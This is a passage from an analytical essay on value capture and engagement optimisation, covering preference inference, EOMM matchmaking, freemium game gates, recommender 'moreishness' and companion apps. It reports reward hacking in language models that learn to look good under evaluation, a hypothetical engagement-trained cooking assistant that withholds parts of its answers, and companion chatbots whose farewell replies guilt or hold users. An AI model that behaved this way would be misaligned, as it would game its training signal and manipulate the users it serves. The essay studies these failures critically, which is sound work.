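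But the two explanations make different predictions about what happens when the reward ends. Holmström and Milgrom's teacher has the same preferences throughout, so if the school drops the bonus, she will return to making her pupils curious. A teacher whose values have been captured thinks that good teaching *is* high scores, and she will keep preparing pupils for tests even on a flat salary. So changing the pay scheme would be enough for the first teacher, but the captured teacher would also have to reconsider what she is teaching for.

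The sceptic's explanation also needs someone whose incentives conflict with someone else's interests. But no employer or insurer is involved when a man buys his own counter, shows the total to nobody and gives up climbing. The sceptic could reply that the pleasure of watching the number rise is itself an incentive, but then anything a person enjoys counts as an incentive, and the sceptic still hasn't explained why the man used to enjoy climbing and now prefers the number.

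The objection therefore fails against the concept but is strong against many of the examples. Nguyen considers the existence of value capture well documented, but outside rewards could explain both the law schools' pursuit of rank and governments' interest in the Human Development Index. To establish capture in a particular case, researchers have to rule out this explanation, and few of the studies so far have done so.

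An incentive may also be the first stage of capture. A bonus could give the teacher a reason to watch her pupils' scores, and after ten years of watching them, she may have no other way of telling whether a lesson went well.

### What a system learns from a captured person

The difference between a neglected goal and a lost one matters for AI systems that infer people's preferences from their choices. Suppose such a system has to plan the man's exercise. It assumes that he values his week at a√s + b√c, that he picks the best split he can, and that it only has to estimate the weights *a* and *b*.

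At the best split, a little more time spent walking is worth as much to him as a little more spent climbing, since otherwise he would do better by moving time from one to the other. This gives the rule b/a = √(c/s). If he spends five hours a week on each, the system correctly infers that he values them equally. Nine hours of walking and one of climbing would imply that climbing has a third of the weight of walking. Ten hours of walking and no climbing would imply that climbing has a weight of exactly zero, and an assistant that relied on this estimate would never suggest climbing again. No positive weight would fit that week, because the formula would then always make the first few minutes of climbing worth giving up a few minutes of walking.

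The system can check its estimate by asking the man what he values. If he walks only because his insurer pays him, he will say that he misses climbing, and the system can correct its estimate. But if the score has fully captured his values, he may say that he cares about walking and that climbing was a waste of time. The system's confidence in its estimate will then probably rise because his answer matches his behavior, although both reflect the same change in him. In application capture, he would still say that he loves to climb, but he might also rate a week without climbing as excellent.

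The system has learned his present preferences accurately, so it is not obvious that it has made a mistake. It is wrong only if it is meant to find out what makes his weeks go well, and in that case his choices and his answers are both poor evidence.

Developers of language models face a related problem. They commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of how this goes wrong. A model has three possible answers to a question:

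| Answer | How often the model gives it at first | True acceptability | Irrelevant appeal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60 percent acceptability and 40 percent irrelevant appeal. A model that maximises it will always give answer C, the worst of the three, so average acceptability falls from about 0.74 to 0.4. The reward looks sensible at first because it ranks A above B and the model hardly ever gives C.

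*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises a larger experiment from 2023 in which researchers observed the same pattern. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then declined. The paper also lists some partial remedies, including combining several reward models and adjusting their scores pessimistically. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that large models rarely fail completely at a task when this happens. They learn to look good under evaluation without doing what the developers wanted, which makes the failure harder to spot.

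These are cases of Goodhart's law, because the developers still want good answers. They can also test for the problem if they have a better standard to compare with. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over a window of recent outputs. The correlation is close to 1 while the proxy works, and drifts towards 0 or below when the model starts to exploit it.

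The test is only as reliable as the standard it compares the metric with. The researchers in the 2023 experiment kept the gold reward model fixed, but people's judgements can change. Suppose a developer checks an exercise assistant by comparing a man's step counts with how he rates his weeks. Once his values have been captured, he rates weeks with more steps higher. The correlation stays close to 1, so the developer sees no sign of a problem.

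### Richer descriptions of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems need a better way of representing what people care about, because a ranking of someone's preferences mixes her values with everything else that affects her behaviour. A woman who puts her career ahead of her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and her choices look the same either way.

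Economists have tried to solve this by leaving out choices that people make under distorting conditions, such as addiction. But a record of a person's choices doesn't show which conditions distorted them. Deciding whether a step counter distorts choices requires a view about what exercise is for.

Edelman and colleagues are also sceptical of relying on words alone to specify values. If developers tell a system to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't settle whether the system should give the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts. Edelman and colleagues propose what they call thick models of value, which also represent why someone values a thing and how their values fit together. An assistant with such a model might find out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy in moving, not just better test results. They cite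 Nguyen's earlier work, and one danger they hope to prevent is people drifting towards "thin, easily optimizable objectives".

Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman introduced in 2024. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing, and leaves out anything they value only as a means to something else. Some people at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have an abortion because of what the Bible says, but came to focus on whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser, and the researchers combine these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89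 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

That is encouraging for a method of settling public disagreements, but it doesn't show that the interviews can recover a value that a metric has replaced. They might help a man who, when asked what all the walking is for, remembers that he used to enjoy the climbing wall. But the interviewer can leave out a value only if the man recognises it as a means to something else. If the score has fully captured his values, he will sincerely list his steps among the things he values for their own sake.

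Another idea from Edelman and colleagues seems more useful here. They suggest that one value can count as an improvement on another if it corrects an error or an omission. When the man stops valuing climbing, he corrects no obvious error and leaves out something he used to care about. A system that had recorded his reasons for climbing before he bought the device could point this out and ask him what had changed. He might have a good answer, such as a bad fall. If his only reason is that climbing doesn't add to his total, the system has reason to doubt its estimate that climbing is worth nothing. Nobody seems to have tested this on people whose values a metric has captured, and Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

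## How game systems set difficulty to keep people playing

A company that runs an online game can control its difficulty, whereas the man's exercise device could count his walking but not make his route steeper. The company can choose a player's opponents, how hard her next puzzle is and how long she has to wait between attempts, and it can see within hours whether she comes back. Games therefore offer the clearest examples of software that sets obstacles to raise engagement. But it is hard to tell chosen obstacles from imposed ones in games, because people come to them looking for difficulty.

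### Pairing players by their risk of leaving

Most online games try to match opponents of similar skill, on the assumption that players enjoy close contests most. *EOMM* (Engagement Optimized Matchmaking), a 2017 paper by Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, most of whom worked at the games company Electronic Arts (EA), instead proposes pairing players so that as few as possible are likely to churn. Players churn when they stop playing for a set period, such as seven days, though they may still come back later.

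For one-against-one games, the system works in three steps:

1. It predicts how likely each waiting player is to churn after a win, a loss or a draw, given her recent matches and how often she plays.
2. For every possible pair, it estimates the chance of each result from the two players' skill ratings, and uses these chances to calculate the expected churn of both players together.
3. It finds the way of pairing everyone that gives the lowest total.

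Let *s* stand for everything the system knows about a player, and c(sᵢ, sⱼ) for the chance that player *i* churns after meeting player *j*. The best set of pairs, M\*, is then

M\* = arg min over M of Σ [c(sᵢ, sⱼ) + c(sⱼ, sᵢ)]

where M is any way of putting every waiting player into exactly one pair, and the sum runs over the pairs in M. Each pair contributes two terms because the same match can affect its two players differently. Twenty players can pair off in more than 650 million ways, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

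Chen and colleagues assume that an opponent affects a player's churn only through the result of the match. This makes the predictions much simpler, and it also means the system treats narrow and humiliating defeats the same when it pairs players.

Figures from an unnamed popular EA game illustrate the importance of recent results. They show the share of players who stopped playing for seven days after each sequence of wins (W), losses (L) and draws (D).

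| Last three results | Churn |
|---|---|
| DLW, LLW, LDW, DDD | 2.6–2.7% |
| WWW | 3.7% |
| DLL, LWL, LDL | 4.6–4.7% |
| WWL | 4.9% |
| LLL | 5.1% |

Chen and colleagues don't explain the order of the letters, but the figures make sense if the last letter stands for the latest match. On that reading, every sequence ending in a loss has higher churn than every sequence ending in a win or a draw.

Suppose the system pairs Ana, who has lost her last two matches, with Ben, who has won his last two. If Ana wins, her sequence becomes LLW and Ben's becomes WWL, and their risks of leaving add up to about 2.65 + 4.9 = 7.55 percent. If Ben wins, the sequences are LLL and WWW, and the sum is 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8 percent. A win lowers Ana's risk by 2.45 percentage points but Ben's by only 1.2, so the total is lower when Ben loses.

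The system can choose who plays whom, but not who wins. A pool of four might contain two strong players who have each lost twice and two weaker players who have each won twice. A strong player beats a weaker one 80 percent of the time, and nobody draws. Skill matching would pair the strong players with each other and the weaker players with each other. Whoever won, the summed churn would be 7.75 percent for the strong pair and 8.6 percent for the weaker pair, for a total of 16.35 percent. If each strong player meets a weaker one instead, each pair has an expected sum of 0.8 × 7.55 + 0.2 × 8.8 = 7.8 percent, and the total falls to 15.6 percent. To minimize churn, the system would therefore choose the two lopsided matches.

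This looks like an imposed obstacle for the weaker players. They face opponents who will probably beat them, because that is the easiest way to keep two other people playing. Someone who joined hoping for an even contest would probably object if she knew. Strong players who play for the struggle also have a complaint, since the system has given them an easy win that they may mistake for a return to form.

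The table also shows only a correlation between match results and churn, which may differ from the effect of *causing* a player to win or lose. Weak players may both lose more and quit more easily, in which case some of the difference in churn between LLL and LLW comes from differences between the players. Arranging a win for someone on a losing run would then reduce churn by less than the table implies. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and only an experiment with real players could show how serious it is here.

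### When fair matches are best

Chen and colleagues also work out when their system would agree with ordinary skill matching. They begin with a simple case in which a player's churn depends only on the result of the coming match. If c(W), c(L) and c(D) are the chances of churning after a win, a loss and a draw, fair matches are best when

c(W) + c(L) > 2c(D)

Evenly matched players are supposed to draw more often, so the effect of skill matching depends on how players react to draws. Suppose 3 percent of players quit after a win, 5 percent after a loss and 3.5 percent after a draw. The game then loses an average of 7 players per 100 drawn matches and 8 per 100 decided ones, so the system should match players by skill to produce more draws. But if players find draws dull and 4.5 percent quit after one, the game loses 9 players per 100 drawn matches, and skill matching is the worst policy available.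 If whether players quit depends only on what happened before the match, the choice of opponent makes no difference, and random pairing works as well as any other method.

This argument relies on draws becoming more common as skills get closer, but in the game Chen and colleagues studied, about a fifth of matches ended in a draw whatever the gap in skill. If the share of draws is fixed, every match in the simple case carries the same expected risk of players quitting, so matching by skill does no better or worse than any other policy. In a game like this, the system can gain only from differences between players, such as Ana having lost twice and Ben having won twice.

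### Simulations and live players

To test the system, Chen and colleagues built models of skill and churn from 36.9 million matches played by 1.68 million people in the first half of 2016, then simulated pools of waiting players. In the simulation, a player churned if she didn't play again within eight hours, so churn rates are far higher than in the seven-day figures. The table gives the average number of players retained after one match, over 10,000 simulated rounds for each pool size.

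| Method | 100 players | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total churn, as a check | 51.50 | 103.39 | 154.57 | 206.65 | 258.21 |
| Similar skill | 52.52 | 103.96 | 156.05 | 207.43 | 259.24 |
| Random | 51.81 | 103.97 | 156.09 | 207.09 | 259.65 |
| Lowest total churn (EOMM) | 51.90 | 104.24 | 157.50 | 209.37 | 261.19 |

In the four larger pools of simulated players, the system kept between 0.3 and 0.9 percent more players than skill matching did. The simulation used the same churn model to choose the pairs and to decide who left, so it couldn't have revealed that the model was wrong about real people. If the model is right, the gain is less than 1 percent per match.

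In the smallest pool, skill matching did better, which is puzzling. Chen and colleagues suggest that randomness matters more in small pools. But over 10,000 rounds, chance should shift each average by only about 0.05 of a player, and the gap between the averages is 0.62.

They also calculate that the gain would grow to about 15 percent for people who play 20 matches within eight hours, since 1.007 to the power of 20 is about 1.15. At the simulation's average rate, however, only about two players in a million would still be playing after 20 matches. Real players vary, and the keenest are much less likely to stop than the average player, but a 15 percent gain among those who remain is a poor measure of the effect on the whole population.

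*Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, by Mingliu Chen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei, presents a more recent model in which each match affects the mix of players available later. In the simplest version, players have one of two skill levels and leave only after a losing streak. When the researchers applied an extended version to data from an online chess site, they found that the best policy would raise engagement by 4 to 6 percent over skill matching. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) reports that the data covered 5.4 million matches on Lichess and that the gain could reach 50 percent under certain theoretical conditions. Lei comments that "fairness and engagement are not always the same thing". The 4 to 6 percent gain is also calculated from past matches, and no one was given different opponents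 to test it.

The chess model also covers software opponents, or bots. Bots are useful to a company because a player can beat one without another player losing. The researchers found that careful matchmaking could replace some bots, reducing their share by 3 percent. They also found that letting people pay for an advantage can raise engagement when most players are weak, because the payments change the mix of skill levels.

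The best evidence from live players suggests that fair matches keep more people playing. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) describes an experiment in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*, a team shooting game. In early 2024, the company relaxed skill matching for half of its North American players and compared them with the rest after a month. Among players with looser matching, the share who returned within 14 days fell at all skill levels except the top tenth, where it rose. Quitting mid-match became more common for 80 percent of players.

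This suggests that unfair matches drive away most players in at least one large game, so a system that uses them must first make up for the players it loses. It doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, because looser rules produce lopsided matches haphazardly, whereas their system would pick the ones that its model predicted would keep people playing. Activision also reports that players quit less in matches they describe as fun, which suggests that its engagement figures reflect something players care about. When the company tried stricter matching, 90 percent of players quit less often, but the most skilled players had a worse time, so it didn't adopt the change.

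### What EA has said

Chen and colleagues don't report that any game has used their system, EOMM. Many players of *Apex Legends*, a shooting game from EA's studio Respawn, suspected that the game used it. Respawn denied this in its *Apex Legends Matchmaking Update* (2023), writing that it doesn't give people harder matches to slow them down when they are winning, and that "we never build an algorithm that is directly optimizing for retention". Aaron Li, one of the studio's designers, also told a player that "Apex Legends does NOT use EOMM", in a reply quoted in Twinfinite's *Apex Legends Dev Responds After Matchmaking Changes Accused of Being a “Lie”*.

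Players can't tell from their own experience whether a matchmaking system is designed to stop them from winning. Under ordinary skill matching, someone who keeps winning gets a higher rating and meets stronger opponents, which is also what she would notice if the system were designed to stop her. Streaks also happen by chance. Activision points out that about 3 percent of players will lose five perfectly even matches in a row.

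Respawn does use retention to evaluate changes. It can't measure fun, so it checks whether people keep coming back over a month or more, and it is unlikely to adopt a change worldwide unless long-term retention improves. Choosing versions by retention puts some of the same pressure on the design, but the pressure acts much more slowly and is weaker, because each version Respawn tests is an attempt to make matches fairer. A version that happened to keep people playing by frustrating them could still pass the test.

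A group of players in California brought a class action against EA over its sports games. According to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*, they claimed that hidden difficulty adjustments made people think their teams were worse than they were, to get them to buy packs of new players. Francis (2021) reports that they dropped the case after EA let them review technical information. EA's *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* confirms that the company owns a patent on such technology, but states that the technology has never been in its FIFA, Madden or NHL games and that EA wouldn't use it to help or hinder players in any online multiplayer mode.

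Both statements are specific, and the plaintiffs' withdrawal gives the second some outside support. But neither rules out engagement-based matchmaking across all of EA's games, because Respawn's statement was about *Apex Legends* and EA's was about difficulty.

### Adjusting the puzzle to the player

EA's patent covers dynamic difficulty adjustment, in which a game becomes easier or harder depending on how the player is doing. There is a good case for this. Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga (2020), in *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames*, start from the idea that games are most entertaining when their difficulty suits the player's skill. A level that absorbs an expert may defeat a beginner repeatedly, and one that suits the beginner will bore the expert. Climbers can choose a suitable route from a guidebook. A game that adjusts itself can similarly find the right challenge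 for players who don't know their own ability, and keep it within reach as they improve.

Early systems adjusted the difficulty when a player seemed bored or frustrated. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), Xue and colleagues instead adjusted it to maximise how long a player stayed in the game, modelling her progress through the levels as a network of states with a probability for each move between them. They used the method in several EA games and observed up to 9 percent more engagement, with no real change in revenue.

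The time a player spends in a game doesn't show that its challenge is well judged. For example, in a hypothetical game with ten levels, a player never leaves after passing a level but has a 5 percent chance of giving up for good after each failed attempt. The designer can set her chance of passing on each attempt.

| Chance of passing an attempt | Chance of finishing the game | Average number of attempts |
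|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 10.8 |
| 50% | 61% | 15.4 |
| 20% | 16% | 21.0 |
| 12% | 4% | 21.7 |

A designer who wanted as many attempts as possible would choose a pass rate of about 12 percent, at which hardly anyone finishes. But if the player is less patient and gives up after one failure in five, the number of attempts is highest when she can't fail at all. In this example, maximising attempts means giving more persistent players harder games. Real players probably become more likely to give up as their failures mount, which would favour easier levels. Still, the difficulty that produces the most attempts depends on what people will put up with, which may be quite different from what they enjoy.

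*Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) reports a trial in a free mobile puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*, in which players match three or more pieces of one colour. To keep players who were drifting away, the company selected about 330,000 who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week. It gave a random 42 percent of them easier boards, where pieces of the same colour appeared together more often, especially for those who had played least.

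On the first day, these players won 51 percent of their rounds, compared with 37 percent for the others. They also played more rounds (6.8 versus 5.6), and more of them came back the next day (32 percent versus 30 percent). After a month, they had played about ten more rounds on average and reached level 44, while the others had reached level 42.

This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, and it suggests that many of the players had found the game too hard. They chose to play the extra rounds. However, the level of help depended on their risk of leaving, not on what they wanted from the game. If two people were stuck on the same level, the one who had lost interest would get an easier board, while the one who tried every day would get no help.

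Players also couldn't easily see the help, because the boards looked random with or without it. The father whose son slipped him cash at Monopoly to keep the game going knew he was being helped, but a player who finally clears a level on an easier board may think she has improved. That matters little to someone who wants a pleasant ten minutes on the bus, but someone who plays to find out how good she is has more reason to care, and might turn the help down if the game offered it openly.

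### Waiting, grinding and paying to stop

The puzzle game also contained obstacles unrelated to its puzzles. A player had at most five lives, lost one each time she failed a level, and got one back every 30 minutes. After level 40, and every 20 levels after that, she reached a gate and had to wait five days to try a new level. She could replay old levels in the meantime, or pay about a dollar to pass the gate immediately. She could also buy lives, and extras that made a level easier.

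Ascarza and colleagues found that players were more likely to stop playing for at least 30 days at the gates than at other levels. The company kept the gates because they made money, and its revenue rose sharply just after each one. Similarly, across the first 100 levels, players spent real money more often on harder levels (a correlation of 0.55), and a larger share of them stopped playing for 30 days without passing the level (0.88). These correlations don't prove that difficulty caused the spending, but the company evidently thought it did, since it had been raising difficulty to encourage purchases.

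A gate is about as clear an imposed obstacle as a game can have. A hard level at least gives the player something to do. At a gate, the new levels are already available, as the runner's comparison was when her app locked the page, and the company withholds them so that it can sell a way to skip the wait. A five-day wait is a clumsy way to help players who want to be stopped from playing all evening, and a company that meant it as help would have no reason to charge for ending it. A few players may still welcome the pause, and offering some people the skip for free would show how many.

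The trial also shows how the two kinds of obstacle interact. Players with easier boards were less likely to use extras in any given round, but more likely to pay when stopped at a gate. Their chance of spending real money in a round while stopped there was 0.124 percent, compared with 0.105 percent for the others. Ascarza and colleagues think progress had made these players keener to continue. The difference is small, though, and easier puzzles also change who reaches a gate, so the groups compared there are no longer fully randomised. If their explanation is right, a company can earn more by easing the puzzles people came to solve and charging them to get past unwanted gates.

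Overall spending rose among the players with easier boards, so in this case the company's interests and the players' partly coincided. The trial left out people who already play a great deal, and their interests may not coincide with the company's. Only 4.1 percent of the players who stayed beyond four weeks had spent money in that time, and this small group provides much of the revenue.

Grind is a less obvious way to sell relief. Players use the word for repetitive tasks that bring slow progress, such as beating the same weak enemies for hours to afford a better sword. Some players find this restful and enjoy it as part of the game. But many games also sell a shortcut, which players have little reason to buy if the ordinary route is short and pleasant. The company therefore has a reason to make that route longer than players would like. The game designer Adrian Hon, whom Egerton quotes,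 thinks the industry's pursuit of revenue has filled games with "unwelcome grind and compulsive behaviour".

### Games that damage play

Hon includes achievements among the features that can have this effect. Some reward players for doing things that few would otherwise do. One in *Final Fantasy IX* requires 1,000 jumps over a skipping rope in a minor early episode. Players can ignore it without making the game harder, but Egerton thinks such targets discourage those who would rather decide for themselves what counts as success.

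He names two kinds of play that suffer, roleplay and authorial play. In his example of roleplay, a player of *Grand Theft Auto III*, a game about a criminal, drives cheap cars and wastes ammunition on destroying expensive ones because he has decided that his character stands for the exploited working class. In authorial play, the reward is exploring what one can make happen. For example, someone building a peaceful, scientific nation in *Civilization VI* loses resources in an attack and then suffers a natural disaster, so she embraces the chaos and declares war on everybody at once. Both players ruin their chances of winning, and a list of achievements would either record their sessions as failures or not record them at all.

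Narrow play isn't bad in itself. People who compete to finish a game as fast as possible skip the story and exploit glitches. Egerton calls this play under constraints, because they have chosen the constraints and can go back to exploring the next day. He worries about inhibited play, in which people can no longer put the constraints aside. Nguyen makes a comparison with yoga classes, whose strict instructions can free people from their habits. Egerton adds that people lose this benefit if someone locks them in the studio.

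The problem can arise without points. The app *Zombies, Run!* motivates runners with a story, which encourages roleplay. Hon contrasts it with generic gamification, but Egerton thinks apps would crowd out other kinds of play in the same way if they all began to demand characters and plots. He is much less worried about challenges players invent for themselves.

Constant rewards may not hold people for long. In Pocket Gamer's *Overgamification is the reason we keep playing*, Dann Sullivan describes a weekend with two games. He uninstalled one, which rewarded everything he did, as soon as its flashy introduction ended, and planned to go back to the other, which left him alone. This is only one person's experience, and the companies that make such games have far more data than he does.

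One objection to Egerton is that players can ignore achievements, as many surely do, but can't ignore a matchmaker or a five-day gate. The pressure to earn achievements is mostly social, since the main consoles let people show their trophies to one another, but people can form habits without being forced. Nintendo has largely kept achievements off its consoles, so researchers could compare how people play the same game there and on an Xbox. They would need to allow for differences between the people who buy each console, perhaps by following players who own both. If those players wander, experiment and lose on purpose more often on the Nintendo version, that would be some evidence for Egerton's worry.

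## How recommenders and chatbots create reasons to stay

The puzzle game's company knew what its five-day gates were for, because someone had to set the length of the wait and the price of skipping it. Similar obstacles can arise without anyone designing them when software selects what people see or read based on how much they then use the product.

Suppose a company trains a cooking assistant to maximise the number of messages people send. A man asks it how to make a white sauce. A language model words its answers differently each time, so he might get the whole recipe, or the whole recipe and an offer to suggest a dish, or most of the recipe and a promise to reveal the trick that prevents lumps. Training then works in a loop:

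1. The assistant answers thousands of similar questions in slightly different ways.
2. The company's software counts the messages each person sends afterwards.
3. Training makes the kinds of answer that preceded more messages more common.
4. The updated assistant answers the next thousands of questions, and the loop starts again.

A man who has the whole recipe can put down his phone and cook, but he has to write again if the answer left out a trick he needs. Answers that hold something back therefore tend to win, and after enough rounds the assistant may hold something back routinely, even though nobody at the company proposed it. The extra question is still an imposed obstacle, because the man would object to it if he knew that the assistant could have told him the trick the first time.

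The loop works even if he has no weakness to exploit, because an answer in two parts takes more messages than an answer in one. The loop also keeps changes he would welcome, such as clearer explanations that get him cooking more often. If withholding part of an answer irritates him and he leaves for good, he sends fewer messages in the long run. Whether the loop favors withholding therefore depends largely on whether the company counts messages over the next ten minutes or the next six months.

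### When more use means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that engagement metrics can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. It compares the company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she is hoping he will take it away.

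Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as what she really wants. She looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. While she is still interested, each item is worth *v* to her on average, but looking at it means giving up *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item, she still wants more with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the item triggers an impulse to look at the next one, whether or not she wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this tendency moreishness.

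A visit has two phases. In the first she is still interested, and this lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second she has had enough but keeps going on impulse, for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items that bring her nothing and still use up her time. The expected length of a visit, *T*, and its expected value to her, *S*, are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

She knows roughly what her visits are like, so if *S* is negative she stays away. Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, and the company steadily makes its content harder to stop consuming without making it better.

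| Chance that an item triggers the impulse | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that sees only the length of visits would count every change down to the fourth row as an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero value, and going any further makes her quit. They think this explains why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users.

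The company could also have reached 15 items per visit by holding her interest for longer, with no impulse. Her visit would then be worth 7.5. The average visit length is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from it whether its users are delighted or about to leave.

Content that is hard to put down is often also better, so moreishness isn't always bad. If *v* rises by 0.4 times *p* in the same example, the value of a visit climbs from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls, reaching zero at about 19 items. A company that optimizes for engagement therefore does some good at first, but keeps increasing moreishness after the value of a visit has started to fall.

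The model is mainly about people who consume too much, but it can be adapted to the withheld recipe. Suppose the man asks five questions in an evening, each answer is worth 4 to him, and reading each message subtracts 1. He gains 15. If the assistant splits every answer over two messages that each take as long to read as the original, he reads ten messages and gains only 10. If it splits every answer over four, he reads 20 messages and gains nothing. His engagement rises and the value he gets falls, even though he never acts on impulse.

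A rival that answered in full would stop this, because the user could switch to it and gain 15. Withholding should therefore be worst where leaving is hard, for example because an assistant remembers years of conversations or the user has grown attached to it.

### What people scroll through and what they say they want

The results above are about invented users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ranking by engagement gives real people things they would not ask for. The study took place on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. For each person, the researchers collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking, which predicts engagement, would have shown first, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in a mixed order and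 rated whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Readers liked the tweets that the engagement ranking picked slightly more overall than those in the other ranking (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Its political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75). Across all tweets, the ones it picked expressed more hostility to the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side.

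Twitter had already found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site when tweets are ranked by engagement than when the newest come first. During that extra time, people apparently got almost no more of what they said they wanted, and they got political tweets they said they wanted less. This is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can differ in a large commercial product, but it isn't evidence of obstacles, because an angry tweet doesn't prevent readers from getting what they came for.

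What people say they want is also an imperfect standard. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by participants' ratings, the result was less angry and less partisan. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side. Tweets hostile to the reader's own side also became less common, while tweets hostile to the other side remained about as common as before.

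### Levels, rewards and goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and here the obstacles are easier to find. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded every screen of five widely used apps, from sign-up to cancellation, in November 2025. Replika, Linky and Paradot each assign a level to the user's relationship with the character, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". All three also give users in-app currency the first time they log in each day. Linky also ranks users on leaderboards.

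Paradot has something similar to the runner's locked page. It tells users that their companion is forming memories of them, but when they try to view those memories, it shows them an offer to upgrade. Rauh and colleagues found it unclear how to unsubscribe from four of the five apps.

People designed these features, including the levels and prices, but they may not all be imposed obstacles. Two researchers examined each app for dark patterns (interfaces that benefit the designer at the user's expense) and sometimes disagreed about cases such as features that unlock at a certain level. Some users presumably enjoy working their way up, as they would in a game about courtship. Users are much less likely to want a subscription that is hard to cancel.

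Nobody scripts each reply the characters write. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when people say goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, users typed a farewell in 12 to 23 percent of cases, and did so more often the longer they had been talking. A farewell clearly signals to the app that the user is about to leave.

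De Freitas and colleagues then tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and sent a farewell. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative, for instance because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the farewell.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
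| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps average 37.4 percent. Some of these replies are mild. The largest category is complaints that the user is leaving too soon, which a human friend might also make. About one in eight replies suggest that the user can't leave without the companion's permission.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep talking. In a separate survey, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied that way.

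| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

People who were told there was one more thing sent nearly 16 times as many messages as those who got a neutral farewell. The ratio is high partly because hardly anyone replied to the neutral farewell. The difference was about three messages and 80 seconds. Participants also had less reason to leave than ordinary users, because they had set aside time for a paid study, and some may have thought the teaser was part of the task.

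People stayed partly out of curiosity and politeness. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the teaser raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but didn't change how much they expected to enjoy continuing. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. In the first experiment, three quarters of those whose later messages the researchers examined had repeated that they wanted to go. Many were just being polite, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

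The last column of the table suggests that software selecting replies by the number of messages sent would choose the teaser, even if it also counted the people who left. The teaser prolongs the conversation most and doesn't seem to put anyone off. Grabbing the user's arm also prolongs the conversation, but it puts people off the app, so a company that tracked churn would probably notice the damage.

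It is unknown whether the apps' farewells arose in this way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of adjusting the models. Imitation is another possibility, because language models are trained on a lot of fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay, and users write many of the characters on these platforms. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

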